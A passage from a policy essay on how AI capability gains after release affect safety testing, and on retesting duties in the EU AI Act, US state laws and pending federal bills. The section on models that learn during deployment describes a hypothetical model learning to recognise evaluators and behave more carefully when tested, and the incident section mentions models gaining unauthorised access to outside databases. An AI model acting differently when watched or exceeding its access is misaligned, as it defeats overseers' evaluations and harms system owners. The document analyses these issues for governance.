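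Ord's conclusion became milder between the two versions. In February he wrote that rapid scaling of inference would "derail" governance by training compute. In October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and he changed a section heading from "breaking" the strategy to complicating it. He added that regulators need not abandon training-compute thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among those above the thresholds.

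The October version also suggests that regulators could make up for a weak compute threshold by testing models' abilities with a large inference budget to identify the risky ones. Ord says the EU's AI Act would allow this but SB 53 would not. His argument weakens the case for a mandate that relies on training compute alone to decide which models to test, but it gives no reason to distrust the results of a properly run test. Regulators cannot run long, expensive tests on every model to find out which ones deserve them, so training compute could still serve as a cheap first screen, perhaps with a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Ord considers a rule of this kind but worries that it would blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds useful.

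In February, Ord raised a deeper difficulty. Existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, but if a law also counted inference compute, whether it covered a model would depend on how someone used the model. He thought this was a different kind of rule and harder to write.

### Regulating the developer

A regulator who wants to follow a model through all its later changes first has to decide when it has become a different model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan say they think the law should avoid this question. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

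Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that developers often make new systems by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding old ones. This complicates any law that requires developers to disclose risks with each new model. If every small change to the weights or the scaffold counts as a new model, the duty becomes unworkable. If only large changes count, the law needs a general definition of "large", and nobody is sure which technical changes create serious risks. A definition written today could easily miss the changes that matter. This argument bears more directly on capability gains after release than any other in this literature, because any rule for when to re-test a model needs the same definition that they think lawmakers will struggle to write.

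They find measuring compute just as awkward, because it is unclear whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, to run a failed training attempt that engineers restarted halfway, or to keep training a model on its users' interactions. A law can settle each of these questions, but states may settle them differently, and developers will have reason to keep their models just below whatever threshold results.

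Triggers based on dangerous abilities would avoid some of this but create a worse incentive. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous new tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system, so nobody would have to decide whether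 a changed model counted as a new one.

This closes a gap in Anthropic's current policy, under which an outsider's scaffold for an old model would not require an analysis before the next regular report. If Anthropic noticed the gain, the next disclosure would have to include it, and if Anthropic itself adopted the scaffold, it might have to report that immediately. But the developer has to notice the gain first, and a capability test is the obvious way to do that. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that new abilities would still be hard to detect and measure under their scheme, but say the law would no longer add problems of its own.

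Anderljung and colleagues compared licensing a frontier model to approving a medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a medicine does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does after shipping it. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. In their view, an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people, whose developer can alter it at any time, looks more like the bank's product.

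The bank analogy fits changes made by the developer, but it fits badly when a customer builds a better scaffold or a stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model, because neither works for the company that the law supervises. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a similar problem when they consider the objection that their rule covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, supervising the largest developers may not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest. They still think supervising the largest developers would be necessary.

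Their proposal does not rule out mandatory testing. It leaves open what the law should require of covered companies, with options ranging from disclosure to the continuous inspection and licensing that nuclear power plants face. A legislator could accept every argument in the paper and still order each covered developer to test its models before release. The drafting problem would return only if the order had to define a release.

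Ball separately criticized the executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the framework could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* (2026) quotes Ball calling the benefit "barely articulable" and asking what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make the models safer. Ball also objected that the classified thresholds would leave researchers unsure whether the order covered the model they were training.

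His question about what a 30-day government review achieves is fair, and it applies whether or not models improve after release. One possible answer is that the review can be useful without making the model safer. If officials learn that a model can break into a certain kind of network, they have some time to protect their own networks before others can use the model, although 30 days is not long for that.

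### Models that learn while people use them

All of these arguments assume that a released model's weights stay fixed until somebody deliberately changes them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers what would happen if they did not. Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it, so people use the same model that the testers examined. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model.

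The piece follows an imaginary coding assistant for six months after it passes its tests. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually becomes better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses a request, and because most of these users turn out to be harmless, it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and behave more carefully in response. Although nobody attacks the model or decides to update it, the test report no longer describes it accurately.

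Continuously testing a model that learns from its interactions would not be a complete answer, because the model would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without getting safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests other responses. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version and require a new evaluation if it goes further. Developers could log what the model learned, or separate the parts that implement safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Regulators could also replace one-off approval with continuous certification. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. Measuring drift would be especially difficult, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

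According to the piece, continual learning at scale has not arrived for frontier models and may be some way off, so this argument is weak evidence against a testing law passed now. But it is a reason to write such a law in terms of changes in what a model does, since a law that refers to numbered versions would fail if developers stopped issuing them.

The piece also treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update, even though new scaffolds and larger budgets can make the same model more capable.

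### Duties, audits and incident reports

Critics of one-time tests propose several tools to replace or supplement them. The tools that apply to companies address dangers that no test of a model could reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a thief who steals a powerful training method, a saboteur on the staff, and a company that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to guard against both. They also point out that two models can be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Testers who examined each alone might pass both.

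California's SB 53 is the main American experiment with duties of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues support the approach and see disclosure as working alongside testing, but they say California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also expect many governments to want confidence that models have had suitable safety tests before release.

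Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from continuing a poor practice. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for a federal law and chooses its evidence to support that goal, although the retreat in Anthropic's policy is on the public record.

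An audit can show whether a company did what it said it did. For example, an auditor with access to Anthropic's internal report on the techniques its early tests left out could have raised the problem with a regulator. Mowshowitz reports that US Representative Lori Trahan has proposed that the government accredit private organisations to work inside frontier labs, assess their safety practices and call in enforcers when the labs fall short.

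An auditor is well placed to catch capabilities that testing missed, but less likely to catch those gained after release, because customers who build better scaffolds do so outside the company, where the auditor doesn't work. If the company has run no serious capability test, an auditor can report that, but someone still has to run one. Audits are a way to make tests more trustworthy, and a mandate could sensibly require both.

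Unlike tests and audits, incident reports don't require anyone to predict the danger. They record something that has already happened, regardless of who built the scaffold around the model or how large the budget was. A report could alert a regulator to a use that no tester had thought of, or to a new skill in an old model. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If companies report such events honestly, regulators may learn a lot before anything catastrophic happens.

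Incident reports, however, come after the fact. That is tolerable when harms are frequent and small, because early reports can help prevent later harms, but not when the first serious incident could be an engineered pandemic. It is also hard to trace incidents to a particular model. The victim of a hack may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model, and when the attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer has no logs to consult. Regulators who rely on incident reports would probably get a fairly good picture of accidents involving a company's own systems, but a poor one of deliberate attacks by outsiders.

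### Watching and limiting a model in use

Providers who run a model on their own servers can watch how customers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this is easier than training a model to refuse, because an analyst can look for a pattern across an account's requests, which may number in the hundreds, while the model has to assess each request as it arrives. A later attack may also reveal what earlier requests were for. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

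Monitoring how a model is used after release would catch some later gains directly. A customer with a powerful new scaffold still has to send its requests through the provider, so the provider can notice, for example, that one account is probing networks all night.

Regulators could draw on existing technology for most of the 20 inference controls assessed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The paper sorts the controls into those that monitor, verify or enforce, and rates how ready each one is using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It finds that for 15 of the controls, at least one of these providers already sells or uses the underlying technology. These include counting the tokens in each request, tying requests to a known account, capping a customer's rate of use, filtering outputs and suspending access. Two more could be ready within two or three years, including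 a way for secure hardware to certify which model produced an answer. Two need years of research, and Ansari calls the last, measuring the energy each request uses, speculative.

"Ready" is a weak claim, as Ansari says. It means that the technology exists, often because a company needs it for billing, not that the control would satisfy a regulator. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the controls, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

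The more useful part of the paper is Ansari's rating of each control against adversaries with low, medium or high resources, in roles such as user, host or fine-tuner of the model. He rates 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state hosts the model itself, he rates none adequate and 17 inadequate, because nearly all the controls assume that the host cooperates. A fine-tuner can remove any protection built into the weights, but not those a provider operates outside the model, such as a separate filter or the power to close an account.

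This pattern weakens the case for replacing tests with monitoring. The controls work best against casual misuse on a cooperative company's servers, and worst against capable attackers who run their own copy of the model. One of Ansari's 20 controls is itself the reporting of capability evaluation results. It is the only verification tool he rates adequate against fine-tuners at every level of resources, because he reasons that a new evaluation would show that the model's abilities had changed. He flags that rating for reconsideration because companies' current reports are neither independent nor tamper-proof. He would also keep training-compute thresholds as a first screen.

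Privacy is another constraint. Ansari thinks that inspecting individual requests is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and it is unsettled how much of it existing privacy laws allow. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing, so a regulator reviewing six months of a customer's requests would often find no record. Monitors also need to know what to look for, because requests that help with a phishing campaign look like requests for marketing copy. Transcripts of capability tests may be the best available guide to what a dangerous session looks like.

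Limits on inference go further than monitoring because they can prevent a capability gain rather than only record it. Where a model's ability rises with its token budget, capping the budget also limits the ability. Piochi would have developers declare the largest budget a customer can set, and Ansari treats ordinary rate limits as a control that regulators could adopt. But companies set today's limits for commercial reasons, and the limits are generous. According to the documentation that Ansari collected, Anthropic allows a customer on its entry tier 30,000 input tokens a minute, and one on its top tier up to 10 million. A full AISI cyber-range attempt uses 100 million tokens, which would take about 56 hours at the entry-level limit and ten minutes at the top one. The comparison is rough, since AISI and Anthropic may not count tokens in the same way, but it suggests that present limits would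 delay a patient attacker but hardly stop one.

Much tighter limits would hurt the many customers who run long jobs for good reasons. To set a sensible cap, a regulator would need to know roughly what budget makes a model dangerous, which requires testing its capabilities at a series of budgets.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Stronger defences in society at large do not depend on AI developers' cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that email scanners and lists of malicious websites protect people against phishing whoever wrote the message. Repairing a hospital's software likewise protects it whether the attacker uses a new model or an old one, whether or not the model's developer obeys the law, and even if someone has made the model more capable since its release. No other tool in this debate covers later gains so completely. Ball and Ramakrishnan would support a very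 large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading companies, which is the case their own proposal handles worst.

Defences take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the rest of society pays for them while the developers collect the profits. Some harms are also much easier to defend against than others. For example, a company can patch a known software flaw in days, but there is no comparable fix for a new pathogen.

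To decide what to build first, defenders also need to know which attacks are becoming possible. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to supply this early warning, which is less useful if it comes after the model is already in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that good defences will probably include frontier models, since these are likely to be the most capable at defence. Someone will then have to decide when such a model is safe enough to manage a power grid's security.

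## The case for testing again, and what the laws require

The remaining response to later gains is to repeat the test. Supporters accept the critics' main point, that a score describes one configuration of a model on one date, but they think it is an argument only against relying on a single test. Many governments require regular car inspections because cars wear out. A similar mandate for AI would require a new test whenever a model, or the system around it, had changed enough to make the last result unreliable.

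Repeat tests have an advantage over a safety margin because they measure how much a model has improved, while a margin relies on a guess. They can also detect abilities that the first testers missed, because the second team can use elicitation techniques developed since the first test. But new results are useful only while someone can still act on them.

Deciding what should trigger a new test is hard. A calendar rule is easy to enforce but misses a large change made the week after a test. A rule based on changes catches it, but if the rule is too sensitive, it delays developers who want to repair a weak safeguard quickly and gives companies a reason to describe large changes as small ones. Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible for retesting. Most AI rules put the duty on the original developer alone, while American aviation regulators put it on whoever makes the change. For example,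 a firm that wants to fit a new kind of engine to an existing aircraft design needs its own approval even if it did not build the aircraft.

### Europe's duty to reassess

Of the laws and proposals discussed here, only the EU's AI Act both has legal force and requires developers to run tests. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. The Act's preamble adds that the provider should evaluate the model in particular before first putting it on the market, and keep assessing its risks throughout its life. The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

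The details are in a code of practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to repeat their assessments, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and leave a safety margin below that level. The margin has to allow for capabilities the model gains after the assessment, capabilities the assessment missed because of under-elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. The code gives no figure for the margin, so each company has to choose one and justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

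The code requires re-testing in a broad range of situations. Between full assessments, a signatory runs lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, which it can define by time, training compute, inference compute or the tools a model can use. It must update its risk report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training after release, access to more tools, more inference compute, and a material change in how people build the model into other products. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

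This wording deals fairly well with the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, that nobody can say when a changed model becomes a new one. Guidelines the Commission published the same month treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of one life cycle, whether before or after release. A developer therefore has to ask whether the old assessment still holds, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. The weakness is that the developer usually answers this question itself, and it may miss reasonable grounds for doubt if it doesn't look for them.

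For changes made by other people, the guidelines use a much cruder test. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if

*M* > *C* / 3,

where *M* is the compute it used for the modification and *C* is the compute that trained the original. If the original has systemic risk and the modifier doesn't know *C*, the guidelines use the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its place, so the duty begins at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

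Few customers will ever come near that threshold, which is more than 33 times the compute of a typical fine-tuning run, by Davidson and colleagues' estimate. The run that improved Wei and colleagues' hacking model used almost no compute by comparison. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. The rule spares thousands of small firms a duty that most of them couldn't perform, which is a reasonable justification for it. But it is a poor way to find modifications that make a model dangerous, because the compute used for a modification doesn't reliably indicate how much capability it adds.

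### State laws that require reports

Three American states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the three. By September, Broadband Breakfast's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed all three states as having frontier safety laws.

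All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers also have to disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much they used outside evaluators. Deploying a substantially modified model therefore triggers a new report under all three laws, but not a new test.

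Large developers do have an indirect duty to test, because they must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous abilities, and then follow it. A company that had promised to run biological weapons tests on every major update would break the law if it skipped them, but a company could also comply with a framework that commits it to very little testing. SaferAI found many of the published promises vague when it scored them. Illinois also requires outside audits of large developers, which should at least establish whether the promised tests took place. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois require serious safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million in California.

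SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. In effect, the company sets its own threshold, and the state can check only whether the company applied it. This suits a legislature that doubts its own technical judgement, and it produces evidence about how companies think. But two developers could make the same change to similar models, with only one having to publish a new report.

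### A voluntary order and two bills in Congress

No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models. The executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Ball doubted that 30 days of access achieves much, and the order cannot guarantee that the government will examine a later version, because a developer that joins can decline to return with one.

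The American AI Security Act would make that choice a legal requirement. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules for the models the bill covers. Before first releasing a model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

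Gottheimer's is the American proposal closest to the argument for repeat testing, because modified models would go back to the examiners, who could delay them. He wants a government agency to do the testing because, he says, private organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. Either review period he proposes would be short. The NSA would have at most two months to test a model that somebody else built, while Anthropic concluded that testing even its own models every three months risked rushed work.

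If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. American merger law similarly lets companies complete a deal if the authorities have not acted by the end of the waiting period. The provision stops an understaffed agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but the safeguard would be weakest when several companies released models at once and reviewers fell behind. Re-testing makes a backlog more likely, because a developer that updates its model four times a year would need up to four reviews, while a one-time mandate would require only one. To keep the queue manageable, the Commerce Department would have to define "substantial" narrowly. It should probably also exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, so that a developer doesn't have to leave a known weakness in place for a month while it waits.

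A second group of bills relies on reports and private inspectors. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Saxena reports that they later split the 269-page draft into 11 bills, and that its rules for frontier models became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte introduced that bill in the House on 23 July.

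Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic had proposed a similar duty in its July 2025 framework for federal law, which would have developers update a model's published documentation after a substantial revision. The Act's report would have to include any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its safety framework, with their results. Only large developers would need a framework, so a smaller one might have no assessments to report.

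The heavier duties depend on company size, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its own framework. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, both over the same three years. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are adequate. This body would report at least every six months and could report more often if it thought the risks called for it.

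The bill falls just short of a testing mandate, because its sections on reports and inspections do not order anyone to run a capability test on a particular model before its release. It defines an assessment as a review of the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and precautions. To get a licence, an inspector has to explain which benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them current, and the department has to revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. An inspector could hardly meet these conditions without looking at test results.

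The department can also order an extra assessment to monitor a significant change in risk, including a change that follows a substantial modification to a developer's "model, system, or operations". The word "system" covers software that the developer itself has built around the model.

The bill's strongest power applies after release. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then by a final order of up to 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. This would be the only federal power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile this power with the NSA's power to hold up a release. The FRONTIER Act would also displace state rules on the same subjects, and the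 summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. Displacing them would change repeat testing less than it seems, because the federal trigger is nearly the same as the state one.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the FRONTIER Act's progress, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two committees. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the pieces of the package for a floor vote in December. The American AI Security Act has gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

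### What counts as a substantial modification

All the American rules that apply to a model again after release depend on the phrase "substantial modification" or something close to it. The EU's AI Act already defines the phrase for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the rules or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. Like the aviation rule, the Act puts that duty on whoever makes the change, who also takes on the provider's other duties. But the high-risk rules don't apply yet, and they don't govern general-purpose models as such.

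The Great American AI Act draft has the fullest American definition of a substantial modification: "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. The FRONTIER Act repeats the wording.

Part of this definition is circular. A developer has to report its risk assessments when it makes a substantial modification, but a modification is substantial only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. In practice, a company would make a quick judgement about the risk and proceed on that basis. The draft would allow the Commerce Department to supply criteria, while the FRONTIER Act would require it to do so within 180 days. Most of the legal effect of "substantial modification" would come from those regulations.

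The draft also defines an artificial intelligence model as the set of parameter values, or weights, that define a mathematical function from inputs to predictions. A scaffold does not change the weights, so no matter how much a new scaffold improves a model's hacking, it is still legally the same model that the developer tested and reported on.

The draft could cover some scaffolds, because its definition of a substantial modification refers to how the developer deploys a model and doesn't require any change to the weights. A developer that packaged its own model with a powerful scaffold and sold the result as a hacking agent would surely be adding a new feature, and would have to report it. If an outsider built the scaffold, neither party would have to report it, because the outsider has not trained a frontier model and the developer has not changed its own deployment.

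The weights definition causes a separate problem with fine-tuning. If a model is a particular set of numbers, changing any of them produces a different model. On a literal reading, every small update would be a "new" frontier model and would need a report. But another definition in the same draft counts the compute from later fine-tuning towards the total for "such model", which treats the fine-tuned model as the same model. A regulator would probably reject the literal reading, but would then have to decide how much retraining makes a new model, which is the question Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to avoid. The summary of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions a report only for new models and leaves out substantial modifications.

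The FRONTIER Act drops the weights definition and refers instead to the definitions in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter. The cited section defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It does not define "artificial intelligence model", the term on which the bill's other definitions rest. Unless Congress adds a definition in a companion bill, a court would have to choose between the ordinary technical meaning, which is close to the weights, and something closer to a whole system, which might include a scaffold. California's SB 53 takes the second approach, and its definition starts with an engineered system rather than the system's parameters.

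If a law defined a model as the weights together with any scaffold, every customer who wrote a few hundred lines of software would have made a new model, which is the unworkable result that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about. It seems better to define the model as the weights alone and base the trigger for retesting on what a configuration can do. The EU's code does roughly this by tying reassessment to a material change in capability from any of several causes.

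Two details of wording also affect how far these laws reach. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, both exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A developer might cite this exclusion after an attack that used someone else's scaffold. The argument should normally fail, since an AI agent breaks into a network through the model's decisions, but it could succeed if the model had only drafted an email for an otherwise ordinary criminal tool. The laws also describe catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer that offers a model for customers to combine with other software can foresee that some of them will build better scaffolds. A regulator could therefore reasonably read "foreseeable" as requiring the developer to consider later gains in its first assessment, even though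 none of the American texts mentions a safety margin.

### Four changes to one model

An example shows where the rules differ. Say a very large American developer has trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, tested it, and released it in the United States and Europe through a programming interface that already lets customers fine-tune it. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice. Over the following year, four things happen:

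- Another company sells a scaffold that makes the model much better at finding its way through computer networks.
- The developer raises the limit on how many tokens a customer can spend on a task by a factor of ten.
- A customer fine-tunes the model on records of successful intrusions, using 10<sup>22</sup> operations.
- The developer trains the model further and adds a mode in which it reasons at length before it answers.

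The table shows what each rule would then require, treating the bills as if Congress had passed them as they stand.

| Rule and status | Outsider's scaffold | Tenfold token budget | Customer's fine-tuning | New reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its code of practice (law; signing the code is voluntary) | Developer reassesses if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds | Developer reassesses before the change, if it adds materially to capability | Customer has no duty at this size; developer as for the scaffold | Developer reassesses before release |
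| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (state laws; RAISE from January 2027) | Nothing new | Report, if the change is substantial | Nothing new | Report |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Probably nothing | NSA review, if the change is substantial | Probably nothing | NSA review, most likely |
| Great American AI Act (draft) and FRONTIER Act (bill) | No report, but the outside inspector has to correct findings that no longer hold | Report, if the change is substantial; extra inspection possible | As for the scaffold | Report; extra inspection possible |

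The reasoning mode is the easy case, because the developer makes the change itself and sells it as an improvement. The binding rules and the bills would probably all apply again, but with very different results. In Europe the developer would have to assess the model again before customers could use the new mode. Under the American AI Security Act the developer would have to wait for the NSA. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act it could publish a report on the day of release, and the quality of any new tests would depend on what it had promised in its own framework.

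The larger token budget could matter just as much. On the slope in AISI's illustration, a tenfold increase adds about 18 percentage points to a model's success rate on cyber tasks, though to the developer it may be just one number in a price list. The EU's code lists inference compute as a possible cause for reassessment. Under the American texts, the developer decides whether a higher limit is a significant change in how it deploys the model, at least until someone writes detailed criteria. A rise in Piochi's declared ceiling could be one such criterion. If a customer only uses ten times as many tokens within the existing limit, the deployment has not changed and the American triggers would not apply.

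The customer's fine-tuning falls far short of the EU's compute test. A third of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> is about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than 6,000 times what the customer used. Under the two related House bills, the developer would have had to report when it first opened the model to fine-tuning, not each time a customer used the service. That timing is sensible if the testers fine-tune the model on harmful material themselves, because one thorough test could then cover thousands of customers. But the definition of a substantial modification does not specify what the assessment must contain, so the developer could comply by testing only the original model. If the Secretary of Commerce had already issued an emergency order against the original model, the FRONTIER Act would extend the order to fine-tuned versions unless the order provided otherwise.

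The clearest American provision that could deal with the scaffold is on inspections, and appears in both the draft and the FRONTIER Act. If an inspector concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds in light of "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes to a frontier model", they must send the government a supplemental report within seven days. Only the last of these requires a change to the model. If researchers published a demonstration of the scaffold, the inspector could treat it as new information.

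Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would then have seven days to tell the inspector what it was doing about the problem and 21 days to respond to the department. If the inspector found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An emergency order can apply to particular persons or channels of access, so the Secretary might be able to make the developer cut off the company selling the scaffold without withdrawing the model from everyone else.

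All of this depends on the inspector hearing about the scaffold, and a criminal group that builds one will not advertise it as a company selling one would. The duty to inspect also covers only the very large developers, although a scaffold works just as well on a slightly weaker model from a smaller company. And an inspector who reviews documents may have no reason to try the model with new tools. Congress could fix much of this by requiring inspectors to rerun the capability tests for each six-monthly report, using the best scaffolds then publicly available and a generous token budget. Congress would then not need to define a substantial modification, because the tests would be due whether or not anyone had changed the model.

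## How large the gains have been and how well they can be predicted

Rerunning the tests every six months is worthwhile only if a released model's abilities can change much in that time. Supporters of a safety margin need to know the size of the change to set the margin's width. Critics of one-time tests argue, in effect, that the change is too large or too erratic for any margin to cover. Many measurements exist, but most compare two ways of running a model at about the same date, so they show how much a test can miss rather than how much a model gains after the test.

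### The compute-equivalent gain

Enhancements help with different tasks, so it is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by converting every improvement into training compute. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained efficiently with compute *C* and measure its score *p* on a benchmark.
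2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that score as five times the training compute would have done.

Step 3 is the difficult one because researchers don't train a series of large models just for this comparison. Davidson and colleagues searched published papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for small models that outperformed larger ones when only the small model had an enhancement. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain.

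One of their cases is a 2021 experiment with GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The researchers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, then fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 candidate solutions, the verifier rates each one, and the software submits the highest-rated one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems.

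OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to model size. The 175-billion-parameter model took about 26 times as much compute as the small one, which has about 6.7 billion parameters rather than 6 billion, so the gain is above 26. The verifier's training data came to roughly 150 million tokens (7,500 problems × 100 solutions × about 200 tokens), or 0.05% of the original training run. Most of the extra compute was used at run time, because writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much inference compute as writing one.

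Davidson and colleagues analysed 14 enhancements in this way. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many enhancements did not raise the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by 100 or more.

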